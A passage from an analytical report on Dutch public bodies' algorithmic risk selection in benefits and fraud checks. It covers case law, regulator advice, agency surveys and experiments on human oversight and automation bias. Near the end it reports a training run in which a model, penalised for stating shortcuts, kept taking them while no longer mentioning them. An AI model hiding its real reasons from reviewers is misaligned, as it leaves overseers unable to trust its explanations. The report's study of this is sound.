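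Dutch law makes a general exception to Article 22 for public bodies, so a computer may adjust a student grant on its own when a parent's income changes. The exception does not cover decisions based on profiling, which require either a specific law or a human review that makes a real difference.

### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scores how likely a person is to repay a loan and sends the score to banks, where an employee decides whether to lend. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the score itself was an automated decision, because banks turned down almost every applicant whose score was too low. The legal scholar Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, concludes from the ruling that whether a score counts as an automated decision depends on how strongly it influences the person who receives it.

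The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain its method to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the score was calculated.

The ruling alarmed the Dutch government. In March 2024 its lawyer advised that using a profile to select a tax return for an extra check was probably also an automated decision. No Dutch sector had a specific law allowing such decisions, so on this view all risk profiling by public bodies was unlawful.

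The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens took a milder position that October. It advised that a public body may select cases by profile without a specific law, as long as any consequences for the person follow only after meaningful human intervention. The official must be able to judge whether the selection was right in each case, which requires knowing how the selection works and how it influences the final decision.

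The AP attached four other conditions. The public body must examine the risk of discrimination beforehand, check for it again periodically, make sure that selection has no other significant effects, and tell the person about the selection no later than when it announces its decision.

Çapkurt objects that Article 22 sets no requirements for what an official knows, and that the EU court looked at influence instead. Officials who know more about a model are not always less influenced by it. An official who understands it perfectly may still follow it every time, and one who doesn't know that a computer selected the file cannot defer to it.

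Çapkurt seems to be right on the narrow question of whether a decision is automated. But the AP's requirement is useful in practice, because an official who doesn't know why a claim was selected can hardly tell whether the selection was a mistake. An official who knows how the selection works but doesn't see the score could meet both standards.

### The old model under the regulator's test

Much depends on which effects count as significant. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), requests for more information, routine checks and a higher chance that an error is found normally do not. Effects become significant if they last or keep recurring, or if an authority shares the selection with others who may act on it. A greater chance of serious consequences can be enough on its own. The AP also cites Amsterdam appeal court rulings on the taxi platforms Ola and Uber, whose automated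 decisions affected how much drivers worked and earned.

The table applies these criteria to the risk classification model. The assessments in the last column are inferences from the AP's advice, and no court has confirmed them.

| Effect of selection | Had an official looked at the claim first? | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| A new applicant received nothing during the review | No | Probably, if the wait lasted months |
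| A parent waited for a requested increase | No | Depends on the amount and the wait |
| The office asked for documents | Yes | Normally not |
| The office lowered or stopped the benefit | Yes | Yes |

The top row shows the clearest problem. The office held up a new applicant's payment before any official had opened the file, so a person intervened only after the harm had begun. This was probably an unlawful automated decision during the model's last eighteen months, when the GDPR applied. The office could have argued that every check takes time, which would be convincing for a two-week delay but hardly for one of several months.

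The decision to lower or stop a benefit is harder to classify. Caseworkers left the benefit unchanged or raised it in more than a third of the childcare reviews, so selection did not determine the outcome the way a low SCHUFA score did. But caseworkers did not know why the model had selected a claim, so they lacked the knowledge the AP requires.

Even full compliance would have left the all-or-nothing rule in place. The AP writes that a legal consequence will not readily count as a significant effect if it is correct, intended and applies to everybody in the same situation. Until October 2019, the office and the Council of State regarded reclaiming a whole year's benefit as such a consequence.

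Another part of the advice, on decisions made entirely by computer, comes closer to the problem. If an amount is unexpected or large for someone's income, and paying it soon could force that person into steps they cannot undo, the system should set the case aside so that the person can respond first. A demand for €18,030 from a couple earning €20,000 would then go to an official because of its size, whatever their risk score. The official would still need the power to lower the amount.

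### SyRI and the AI Act

A court had already stopped one Dutch risk system, *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI), on other grounds. SyRI combined data from bodies such as the tax authority, the police and municipalities to find possible fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how a separate agency replaced names with codes, ran a secret risk model over the combined data, and restored the identities of the people it flagged. The Ministry of Social Affairs then examined those cases and drew up risk notifications for the participating bodies.

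Six organisations, including a trade union and a lawyers' committee for human rights, sued the state. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But the legislation did not set out which facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk. People were also not told that SyRI had processed their data, so they could not defend themselves. The state did not explain the model to the judges either.

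Officials examined SyRI's results before anyone acted on them, but the court still struck down the legislation. Human review and a proper legal basis are separate requirements, and Çapkurt criticises the AP for overlooking this in its 2024 advice. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius caution that the ruling applies only to SyRI's circumstances and settles little about other fraud detection systems.

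Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds a duty for developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess people's entitlement to essential benefits. For these uses, the duty was to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July has postponed it to 2 December 2027.

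### What public bodies told researchers

In June 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a study of how public bodies select cases by risk and whether they meet the AP's conditions. Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues (2025) carried out the study, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties*, for a network of public service agencies, and the Ministry of the Interior funded it. Staff from several agencies, including the student finance agency DUO, sat on the steering committee, though the researchers alone are responsible for the content.

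Researchers sent a questionnaire to 86 agencies and received 36 complete answers. After a follow-up with a single question, they had answers from 50 agencies on whether they used automated risk selection. Eleven did, 34 did not, and five did not know. The researchers also held group interviews with staff from eleven agencies. They left out municipalities because only one had replied. They did not examine any of the tools in use, so their findings are mostly what agencies report about themselves.

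Several agencies were still drawing up a list of their own tools. Part of the difficulty is deciding what belongs on it, and lawyers disagree about this too. Drouen and colleagues cite three scholars who think the case law best supports treating selection itself as an automated decision when it significantly affects someone. Officials may also be somewhat reluctant to describe a tool as profiling. In 2023 Amsterdam's court of audit found that the city had wrongly classified three of its algorithms as not involving profiling and, according to Çapkurt, suggested that officials might find the word too sensitive.

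#### Tests for discrimination

All eleven agencies reviewed their tools periodically, but some checked only that the software worked. Most had no fixed procedure for checking whether a tool disadvantaged a particular group. Drouen and colleagues could not establish whether the selection rules were based on validated statistical research. Some agencies said privacy law made it hard to use the sensitive data needed to test for bias. Without data on origin, an agency cannot easily tell whether it selects people of one origin too often.

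One agency tried to prevent discrimination by keeping its success rate at or below 50%, reasoning that a higher rate would mean it was focusing too narrowly on certain groups. The rule does not prevent this, because a tool could flag 100 people from the same neighbourhood, be right about 40 of them, and still be under the limit.

A better method, used by a few agencies, is to add randomly chosen files to those selected for review. At one of them, advisers see neither the score nor whether a client was chosen at random. This keeps them from expecting a problem in every file. The agency can also check whether the selected files contain more errors than the random ones.

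#### Impact assessments and the algorithm register

Most of the agencies carried out the data protection assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing. A growing number also used the *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmen* (IAMA), in which staff work through an algorithm's effects on human rights. Agencies found it hard to tell how the two assessments relate, how much detail to include and whether to assess connected processes together. One interviewee thought the usual three years between data protection assessments was too long for this kind of tool.

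Public bodies also describe their algorithms in a national online register. Some interviewees doubted that many citizens benefit from it. An entry can help a journalist or a member of parliament find out that a tool exists, but it does not show whether the tool selected a particular parent's claim. None of the agencies' decisions mentioned that risk selection had played a part, although the AP wants people to know this by the time they receive a decision. Some agencies feared that too much openness would help people avoid checks.

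#### Human intervention and staff knowledge

Nearly all the agencies regarded human intervention as a given, but what it involved varied a good deal. Some let staff see the decision tree behind a selection, while others withheld it so that staff would judge the file without prejudice. One interviewee said employees got no explanation of what the system had done, and conceded that this fell just short of the AP's standard. Another warned that an official who only adds a signature is still following the computer's decision.

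One agency used to make staff follow a fixed series of steps after a selection but now deliberately leaves them room to decide. Another began hiring better-educated decision staff to strengthen their critical judgement. The first change more directly addresses the failure at the Benefits office, where caseworkers had no power to change an absurd result.

Many agencies firmly denied that a file's selection influenced how staff treated it, but Drouen and colleagues found that they offered no evidence for this. They asked whether officials might review a file more strictly if they knew it had been selected as risky, and recommended research on the question. Experiments on officials who use algorithmic advice are directly relevant to it.

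Knowledge of these tools seemed inadequate across all the agencies. The large agencies had enough specialists, but even they were weaker on discrimination law. Of the ten agencies that used risk selection and answered the question, five wanted more expertise. Training consisted mostly of online courses, and one interviewee complained that government-wide courses were too theoretical to guide daily work.

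The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was more sceptical than the agencies. After questioning the tax authority in 2025, it doubted that the tax authority's more than 100 selection tools met the conditions in practice. It had serious concerns about whether the tax authority could show that its selection criteria were objectively justified, and asked it to draw up a plan. The tax authority is only one organisation, but its case suggests that agencies' confidence in their tools may prove unjustified when they are questioned more closely.

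### The cabinet's position in June 2026

The cabinet had accepted the AP's conditions in December 2024. In *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the Ministry of the Interior (BZK) called risk selection essential for agencies that handle very large numbers of cases. It also concluded that meaningful human intervention always took place between selection and any decision, because an employee dealt with the substance of the file first.

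The study does not support that conclusion. The researchers recorded what agencies said without checking it, and one agency admitted to falling short. The ministry also treats the presence of an employee as proof that the intervention is meaningful. The old risk model would have passed this test, since a caseworker reviewed every selected claim before deciding on it. In the same letter, the ministry does acknowledge that the study was too limited to describe public services as a whole.

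The ministry was more cautious about discrimination, which it called an inherent risk of these tools. It conceded that agencies had taken only first steps and did not yet test for it systematically. It is working on a "selectivity scan" with the government's economic research institute, the CPB, and is helping to develop a technical standard for testing profiling algorithms that fall outside the AI Act. That standard could matter a great deal, because Article 14 may never apply to many of the agencies' tools. Most agencies told Drouen and colleagues that their tools were not part of an AI system and were often simple decision trees.

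The cabinet did not propose a law on risk selection. The ministry announced research into whether a specific legal basis would better protect people, and into when agencies may use sensitive data to test for bias. It was also studying possible changes to general administrative law and promised to report on them in October 2026. Agencies are to improve their safeguards in phases, and the cabinet left any permanent funding to later budget decisions.

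### The successor models for rent benefit

When the Benefits office designed a successor to the risk model, staff decided not to reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect claims, so the new model could not learn from decisions made under the all-or-nothing rule. The new model was not self-learning; according to the Ministerie van Financiën (2021), staff set its indicators from practical experience, and a claim that met at least one of them could go to a caseworker.

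In September 2021 the office decided to try the method on 500 rent benefit claims. Under the plan, caseworkers would know why each claim was selected and tell the claimant, so they could ask about that one point without reviewing the rest of the file. They were to start within a month and could respond with personal help, a letter or a correction.

However, practical experience is not a neutral source of indicators. In 2013, staff had also cited their experience with foreign applicants to justify the citizenship indicator. Even a rule that a person can explain may select one group far more often than another.

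The office took up this question in a second pilot, *Indicatie Gericht Behandelen voor de Huurtoeslag* (IGB-huur), which began in June 2024. A ministry memo, *Pilot IGB-Huurtoeslag* (2024), gives two aims: to measure how effective the model and its indicators were, and to collect data to test whether the model selected some groups too often. In May 2025 the Ministerie van Financiën (2025) told parliament that the pilot was complete, that the office had evaluated the model with a human rights assessment, and that the office would start using the model on 1 June.

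Both aims concern the selection, so meeting them would not show whether caseworkers corrected it, repeated it or added bias of their own. The new design makes correction easier, but to find out whether it happens, the office would have to record how often caseworkers clear selected claims, compare the rates between groups, and have a second person review some of the same files without knowing the first verdict.

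### DUO's home visits

The student finance agency DUO used a risk profile to choose which students to investigate when it checked grants for those living away from home. Çapkurt reports that this led to indirect discrimination. This finding does not show whether the staff who handled the selected cases reduced the bias in the selection or added to it.

Even faultless inspectors could not have removed it. Suppose there are 1,000 students in each of two groups, and 50 in each group wrongly claim to live away from home. Using the profile, inspectors visit 200 students in the first group and 40 in the second, and find that 5% of those visited in each group wrongly claim to live away from home.

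| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Students visited | 200 | 40 |
| Wrong claims found | 10 | 2 |
| Honest students visited | 190 | 38 |
| Wrong claims missed | 40 | 48 |

In this invented example, the inspectors judge every student correctly, yet honest students in the first group are five times as likely to get a visit. Dishonest students in the second group are also more likely to avoid being caught. An inspector can correct a mistaken suspicion about one student, but the visit doesn't show which other student should have been visited instead.

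A home visit is also intrusive in itself. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives an unannounced visit prompted only by automatic selection as an example of a far-reaching consequence. Under its advice, human review of such a selection would be meaningful only if it took place before the visit.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

From April to August 2023, Amsterdam tested an algorithm called the Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) on welfare applications to see whether it could detect errors and fraud more effectively than staff. Çapkurt describes unusually thorough preparations. The city analysed the algorithm for bias beforehand, carried out privacy and human rights assessments before and during the pilot, and entered the algorithm in its public register. It also told applicants about the algorithm on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did.

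The algorithm assessed 1,582 applications and flagged 408, about 26%. A staff member first decided whether each flagged application needed a closer look. If it did, an enforcement specialist investigated and gave advice. Otherwise, the application went to an income consultant, as unflagged ones did.

The city gave staff a checklist of six questions to keep them from simply confirming the algorithm's flags. They had to consider whether the three data points that most influenced the algorithm's result clearly indicated a problem. They also looked at the applicant's income, assets and residence status, and at whether the person lived in supported housing. Çapkurt concludes that this was probably not an automated decision under Article 22, because staff had room to decide how to act on a flag.

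The checklist gave reviewers a reason for the selection and a way to reject it before an investigation began, both of which the Benefits office's caseworkers had lacked. It may also have drawn reviewers' attention to the algorithm's grounds for suspicion before they had formed their own view. How well they used their power to reject selections depends on how many of the 408 applications they released and whether those were sound.

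The city did not adopt the Smart Check. It said the algorithm was better than the manual process at picking out applications that deserved investigation, but the city could not rule out bias with certainty. This stated reason concerned the algorithm rather than the reviewers, and fell short of a finding that the algorithm discriminated.

Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, so the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable and how to keep it low. The city's caution is understandable after the benefits scandal, but the manual selection that the algorithm was meant to replace could not have ruled out bias with certainty either, since officials' choices can be biased too.

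## Experiments on officials who use algorithmic advice

Staff at several Dutch agencies have firmly denied that a computer's selection influences how they judge a file. Researchers can test such denials with experiments in which they give people advice, make some of it wrong, and count how often people follow it.

*Automation bias* means following advice because it came from a machine, even when other evidence contradicts it. An official who stops a benefit whenever the computer suggests it may have this bias. *Selective adherence* means following advice when it fits a stereotype, such as when an official follows the computer's suggestion to stop a benefit mainly for parents with foreign names. People also follow wrong advice because they are unsure of the answer, so the cleanest test of automation bias compares how people respond to a machine's advice and to identical advice from a human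 expert.

### Dutch civil servants after the scandal

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared the effects of algorithmic and human advice in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants had to judge teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert.

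| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it fitted a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 | No | Not tested |
| Second | 904 | No | Yes |
| Third | 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert made no significant difference, so the problem was prejudice in how participants used the advice.

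The third experiment took place shortly after the benefits scandal and tested civil servants. Like the earlier participants, they showed no automation bias, but they also did not show the selective adherence found in the second experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. That is plausible, but the two experiments differed in their participants as well as their timing. Civil servants may always have been less prone to selective adherence than other people, or the second result may have been a fluke. The third experiment provides little evidence of how caseworkers behaved while the risk model was in use, because nobody can now run it on the civil servants of 2014.

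Officials can also be selective about which advice they trust when no stereotype is involved. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen found in *'Just like I thought'* that Dutch police officers trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgment. An official who accepts advice only when they already agree with it is unlikely to notice a mistake that they share with the computer.

### Can reviewers prevent discrimination?

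The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers correct a discriminatory system. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany for the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. These people served as the applicants for jobs and loans. Each professional then made twelve choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if the applicant they picked had done many sums or repaid a large amount.

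Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on it would prevent discrimination. Both groups could see how much weight the AI gave to each characteristic.

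The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

The advice still changed who was chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. The generic AI strongly favoured men, and its users discriminated against women and Italians.

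In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, the professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI at all. The professionals seem to have kept the preferences they already had, rather than using the advice selectively to suit them. These data support a more modest claim than the paper's conclusion that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences.

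Summarizing the work, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for people in the position of these professionals, whom biased grades still influenced despite an explicit warning. But they were paid for picking good performers, not for treating applicants equally, so an official whose job is to look for discrimination might do better.

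### Professionals who get wrong advice

An experiment with American caseworkers is closer to benefits work. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help clients apply for food stamps and other programmes. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average, but no power to grant or refuse a benefit.

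Each participant answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules, and the researchers asked them not to use Google or any chatbot. A control group of 31 worked unaided. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared these suggestions in advance and controlled how many were wrong.

| Suggestions shown | Share of suggestions correct | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy |
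|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31 | 49% |
| Low quality | 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| Medium quality | 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| High quality | 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a mediocre chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but on the questions that the control group found easiest, its wrong suggestions cut accuracy by two-thirds. Many of the caseworkers who followed those suggestions would presumably have answered correctly without them.

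The caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, the control group scored 22% and caseworkers with a perfect chatbot scored 65%, although copying every suggestion would have scored 100%. Caseworkers trusted the chatbot too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones, so a general instruction to be more sceptical would have fixed the overtrust but made them reject even more correct advice on hard questions. The experiment had no group that received human advice, so it cannot show whether caseworkers followed the wrong suggestions because they came from a machine.

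Some groups are better at resisting wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. All participants first did five practice rounds in which they learned how accurate they had been. When an AI system then gave wrong advice on an easy case, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The analysis controlled for age, sex, practice scores, experience with AI, and trust in AI. The remaining gap may be due to military training or to the kind of person who gets into West Point.

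A review of earlier research, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), suggests that familiarity with the task matters too. Several of the studies that found automation bias used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to hurry. Three studies of experts doing tasks like their own found much weaker evidence of it, and four found none. These results are encouraging for benefits offices, but there are few such studies, and the Los Angeles caseworkers were experienced too, though they reported that only about half the questions resembled situations they met day to day.

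### Green's case against oversight duties

Many laws allow a public body to use a risky algorithm as long as a person reviews its output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on such review and argues that these policies can make matters worse.

Green starts from the evidence that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong. In several American jurisdictions, judges often detained defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. The usual remedies have also fallen short. Some studies found that explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green also sees a contradiction in agencies adopting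 an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to catch its mistakes.

A duty to review gives false reassurance if the review works badly. An agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man over a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators.

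The Dutch affair fits the first half of this argument better than the second. The government stressed that officials had always made the decisions, not the model, and in June 2026 the cabinet treated an employee's involvement as proof of meaningful review. But the blame did not stay with the caseworkers. The privacy regulator fined the minister, and an earlier cabinet resigned over the affair.

Green would still allow human review, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and show by experiment that the planned form of review works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had been able to examine this justification and a democratic process had approved it.

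### A trial in which review worked

The best reply to Green comes from a field trial in an American county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 referrals to child protection services, which must decide within minutes whether to investigate a family. Teams of about five social workers discussed each referral. For a randomly chosen set, they could also consult an algorithm's prediction, scored from 1 to 20, of how likely the child was to be placed in foster care within two years.

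The social workers knew that the score came from past child welfare records, which they could already look up themselves. Consulting the score was voluntary, and they remained free to decide each case either way. They looked at it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although the teams investigated the same share of families as before and did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. Teams with the score also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, whom they had previously investigated far more often than other low-scoring children. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so that result is less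 certain.

Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse without the social workers. They calculated this instead of testing it, because leaving the decision to the algorithm was neither legal nor practical. The trial was also part of a research programme co-led by the tool's developer, though the researchers registered their plan in advance and measured harm with hospital records that the child protection agency did not control.

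The trial shows that human review of algorithms can work. This is consistent with Green's proposal, since he wants agencies to gather this kind of evidence. But the trial took place under favourable conditions. The social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, understood what the score was based on, and discussed each case with colleagues. A law that only requires a person to be involved doesn't guarantee these conditions.

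Even popular tools need such a test. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with Colorado officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. A language model suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for claimants and employers, and the officials could edit or delete them. Quality assurance staff then assessed the questions.

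The officials rated the system highly, and its questions were much better than those in the original case files. But officials who worked without it in the same trial did just as well and were just as fast. If the agency had relied on staff opinion and a comparison with old files, it would have credited the AI with an improvement that officials could also achieve without it. The system may have made the work of different officials more consistent.

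### What could explain the Dutch decisions

Most of these experiments measure whether people correct a computer's wrong suggestions. The Dutch risk model only selected claims for caseworkers to review, and they did not normally see the score, so simple deference to the model cannot explain why they stopped so many benefits.

Caseworkers knew that someone or something had singled the claim out, and this could have affected their judgment even if they had no irrational trust in computers. Suppose a parent does not answer a letter, and silence is three times as likely if the claim is false as if it is genuine. If a caseworker believes that 5% of claims are false, the silence raises the probability that this one is false to about 14%. If the caseworker believes that 60% of selected claims are false, the same silence raises it to about 82%. These numbers are invented, but 60% is close to the share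 of selected claims that caseworkers lowered or stopped. Starting from that share is sound only if those earlier decisions were right, and many of them were also based on parents not replying.

None of the experiments described here tested whether caseworkers stop more benefits when they are told that files were selected as risky. The Benefits office's study of 2,400 files could not test this either, because both groups it compared had been singled out. A simple, direct test would be to give two groups of caseworkers identical files, tell one group that the files had been selected as risky and the other that they had been drawn at random, and compare how many benefits each group stopped.

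Stereotypes are another possible explanation, since caseworkers could see a parent's nationality. An experiment did test this with Dutch officials, and its result was reassuring, but it dates from after the scandal.

#### The rule

The experiments also provide little evidence about the all-or-nothing rule. Gosciak and colleagues, for example, marked answers against the official rules and did not assess whether those rules were fair. By that standard, a Dutch caseworker who correctly found a €200 shortfall and reclaimed the whole year's benefit would have got full marks.

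Nobody has tested whether caseworkers would have been lenient if the rule had let them. In follow-up interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues, 13 of the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They were volunteers from private companies, but their attitude suggests that giving caseworkers formal discretion would have changed little unless managers had encouraged them to use it.

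#### Workload

The closest evidence on workload comes from an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people reviewed data labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. At the Benefits office, too, stopping a benefit took less effort than following up with a parent who had not replied.

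However, the experiment did not vary caseload, and a heavy caseload differs from the extra effort of one correction. The office also sent caseworkers only as many of the claims the model selected as it thought they could handle, which is some evidence against overwork as the main explanation. The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch (2025) recommends stable, healthy and fair working conditions for people who oversee automated systems. This advice is sensible, but it does not show how much difference better conditions would have made in this case.

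#### Feedback

Caseworkers may rarely have learned that they had wrongly stopped a benefit, because few parents objected and other officials handled the objections. Caseworkers who never heard about successful objections would have had no reason to treat the next unanswered letter differently.

The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed also complained that, without feedback, they could not judge whether their own decisions or the AI's had been right. Everyone in the West Point experiment got feedback during practice, so the experiment cannot show what difference feedback made. A benefits office could find out by telling a randomly chosen half of its caseworkers the outcome of every objection to their decisions, then counting how often colleagues had to reverse each half's later decisions to stop benefits.

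## Which lessons carry over to more capable AI

The risk classification model only chose which claims caseworkers looked at. A language model, software trained on large amounts of text, can summarise a parent's file, draft the decision and answer the parent's questions. A language model that carries out several steps on its own, called an agent, could also request missing papers and record the result. Dutch public bodies have mostly begun with simpler uses.

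### What public bodies use language models for

The broadest Dutch count of generative AI uses is *Overheidsbrede Monitor Generatieve AI* by Hoekstra, Bruijne and colleagues (2025). They found 81 uses between February and June 2025 by searching public sources and the national algorithm register and sending out a survey.

| Task | Uses |
|---|---|
| General assistant for staff | 24 |
| Looking up and analysing information | 18 |
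| Contact with citizens | 11 |
| Improving texts | 6 |
| Translation | 5 |
| Transcription | 4 |
| Checking data | 3 |
| Summarising | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 8 |

Of these tools, 63 were intended for staff and 37 were in daily use. No category covers agents or the drafting of decisions on individual claims. But an official can paste a file into a general assistant and have it draft a decision, and the researchers left out officials' use of chatbots on their own initiative. They also could not determine how representative their examples are.

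NL Digital Government, a government website, reports that the number of uses rose from 8 to 81 in a year, though some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search. Many projects are still small. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *AI-Radar 2026* (2026) surveyed 21 justice and migration organisations. Two thirds were experimenting with AI, mostly language technology, and two thirds had only one or two applications in operation. *How can government scale up AI responsibly?* (2026), from the Dutch research institute TNO, describes AI as increasingly part of everyday government work but hard to expand beyond pilots.

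UWV, which pays unemployment and disability benefits, is starting to use the technology close to individual decisions. It has too few doctors to assess everyone who claims a disability benefit, and some people wait more than a year, according to UWV's *Voortgang op de ontwikkelagenda sociaal medische dienstverlening, eerste kwartaal 2026* (2026). A UWV quarterly overview mentions the start of a pilot that transcribes and summarises speech to save these doctors time on their records. UWV's staff rules (2025) had already listed summarising large amounts of complex text as an opportunity.

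The Benefits office, now called Dienst Toeslagen, is more cautious. Its information plan for 2026 to 2028 lists chatbots, language scans and AI in office software as possible uses, and bars staff from using public tools such as ChatGPT for work. Its policy on algorithms, *Visie op algoritmische systemen*, prohibits basing decisions with legal effects on complex self-learning systems. Staff at another agency told Drouen and colleagues that they would not use generative AI in individual decisions.

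Such limits depend on someone noticing when a tool enters casework. Public bodies don't even agree on how risky the same product is. Hoekstra and colleagues found that the municipality of Zeist and the Dutch media regulator registered Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, as a high-risk system, while five other bodies put it in the lowest category. The Dutch court of audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer, warned in 2024 that agencies have an incentive to avoid the high-risk label because it brings strict rules. The risk also depends on how a product is used. An assistant used to tidy up meeting minutes becomes a casework tool when an official uses it to check whether a parent's papers are complete.

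### Reasons that may be incomplete

The Benefits office's caseworkers did not know why the model had selected a claim. A language model could give them a page of reasons for every selection or draft, but those reasons may leave out what drove the output.

Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that it had accidentally included the model's written reasoning when penalizing shortcuts in one training run. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

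Those percentages show the danger of judging a model by what it writes, but they come from a training run and do not predict how often a model would hide its reasons in benefits work. If an office trained a model by marking down every draft that mentioned nationality, the model might stop mentioning nationality but still rely on it. For the same reason, the caseworkers' files were weak evidence about the influence of nationality.

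A model is easier to test than a caseworker, though. The office could give it the same file twice, changing only the nationality, and repeat this for a thousand files. A caseworker would remember the first version. The test would miss some bias, because a name, a birthplace or a letter in poor Dutch can reveal much the same information as nationality, so the office would have to vary those too.

### A harsh rule applied to more files

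Under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent with a fault in their papers lost the whole year's benefit, even when the caseworker made no mistake. More capable AI would make this failure worse, because a language model could read every family's papers, while the office could only find as many faults as its staff had time to look for. Caseworkers lowered or stopped childcare benefit in about 2,700 cases a year after the risk model selected them.

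In the Council of State's 2016 case, a parent who was €296.20 short stood to lose €8,313. Suppose that 1% of the 583,000 households receiving childcare benefit around 2020 had a similar shortfall. If a system had found them all, the office could have demanded that amount from each of 5,830 families, or €48 million in a single year. The Council of State has since abandoned the rule, but an office could apply another harsh rule just as thoroughly.

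Some agencies told Drouen and colleagues that an employee with no discretion adds little when a computer can follow the same decision tree, and that automation can even be fairer and less prone to error. They are right about mistakes in applying a rule. An employee can also object to the rule itself, but that did not help much in the Netherlands, where managers ignored a lawyer's warning and the highest court overturned the lenient rulings.

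Software could make such objections harder to ignore. A simple program could list every demand for more than three times the amount in dispute; in the 2016 case, the demand was 28 times that amount. But the list would protect parents only if someone had the authority to reduce those demands.

### Old verdicts as examples

The risk model learned from caseworkers' earlier decisions, including decisions to stop benefits because of missing papers. A general language model has learned mainly from other text, so it does not start with those decisions. The problem returns if the office trains the model further on its own archive or lets it look up similar old cases before drafting. The model could then base a new letter on one from 2014 that ended a benefit for insufficient proof.

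Reviewers can also add new mistakes to the training examples. If a hurried reviewer approves a wrong draft, and the office later trains the model on approved drafts, the next version will learn that the mistake was correct.

Dienst Toeslagen's policy addresses part of the old problem. It makes random samples the foundation of the office's checks, so that groups do not look increasingly risky just because the office checks them often. For targeted checks, staff may use only rules written by people and must support them with validated statistical research. This should make the selection of people for checks fairer, but not the assessment of their claims.

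### Summaries in the hands of other teams

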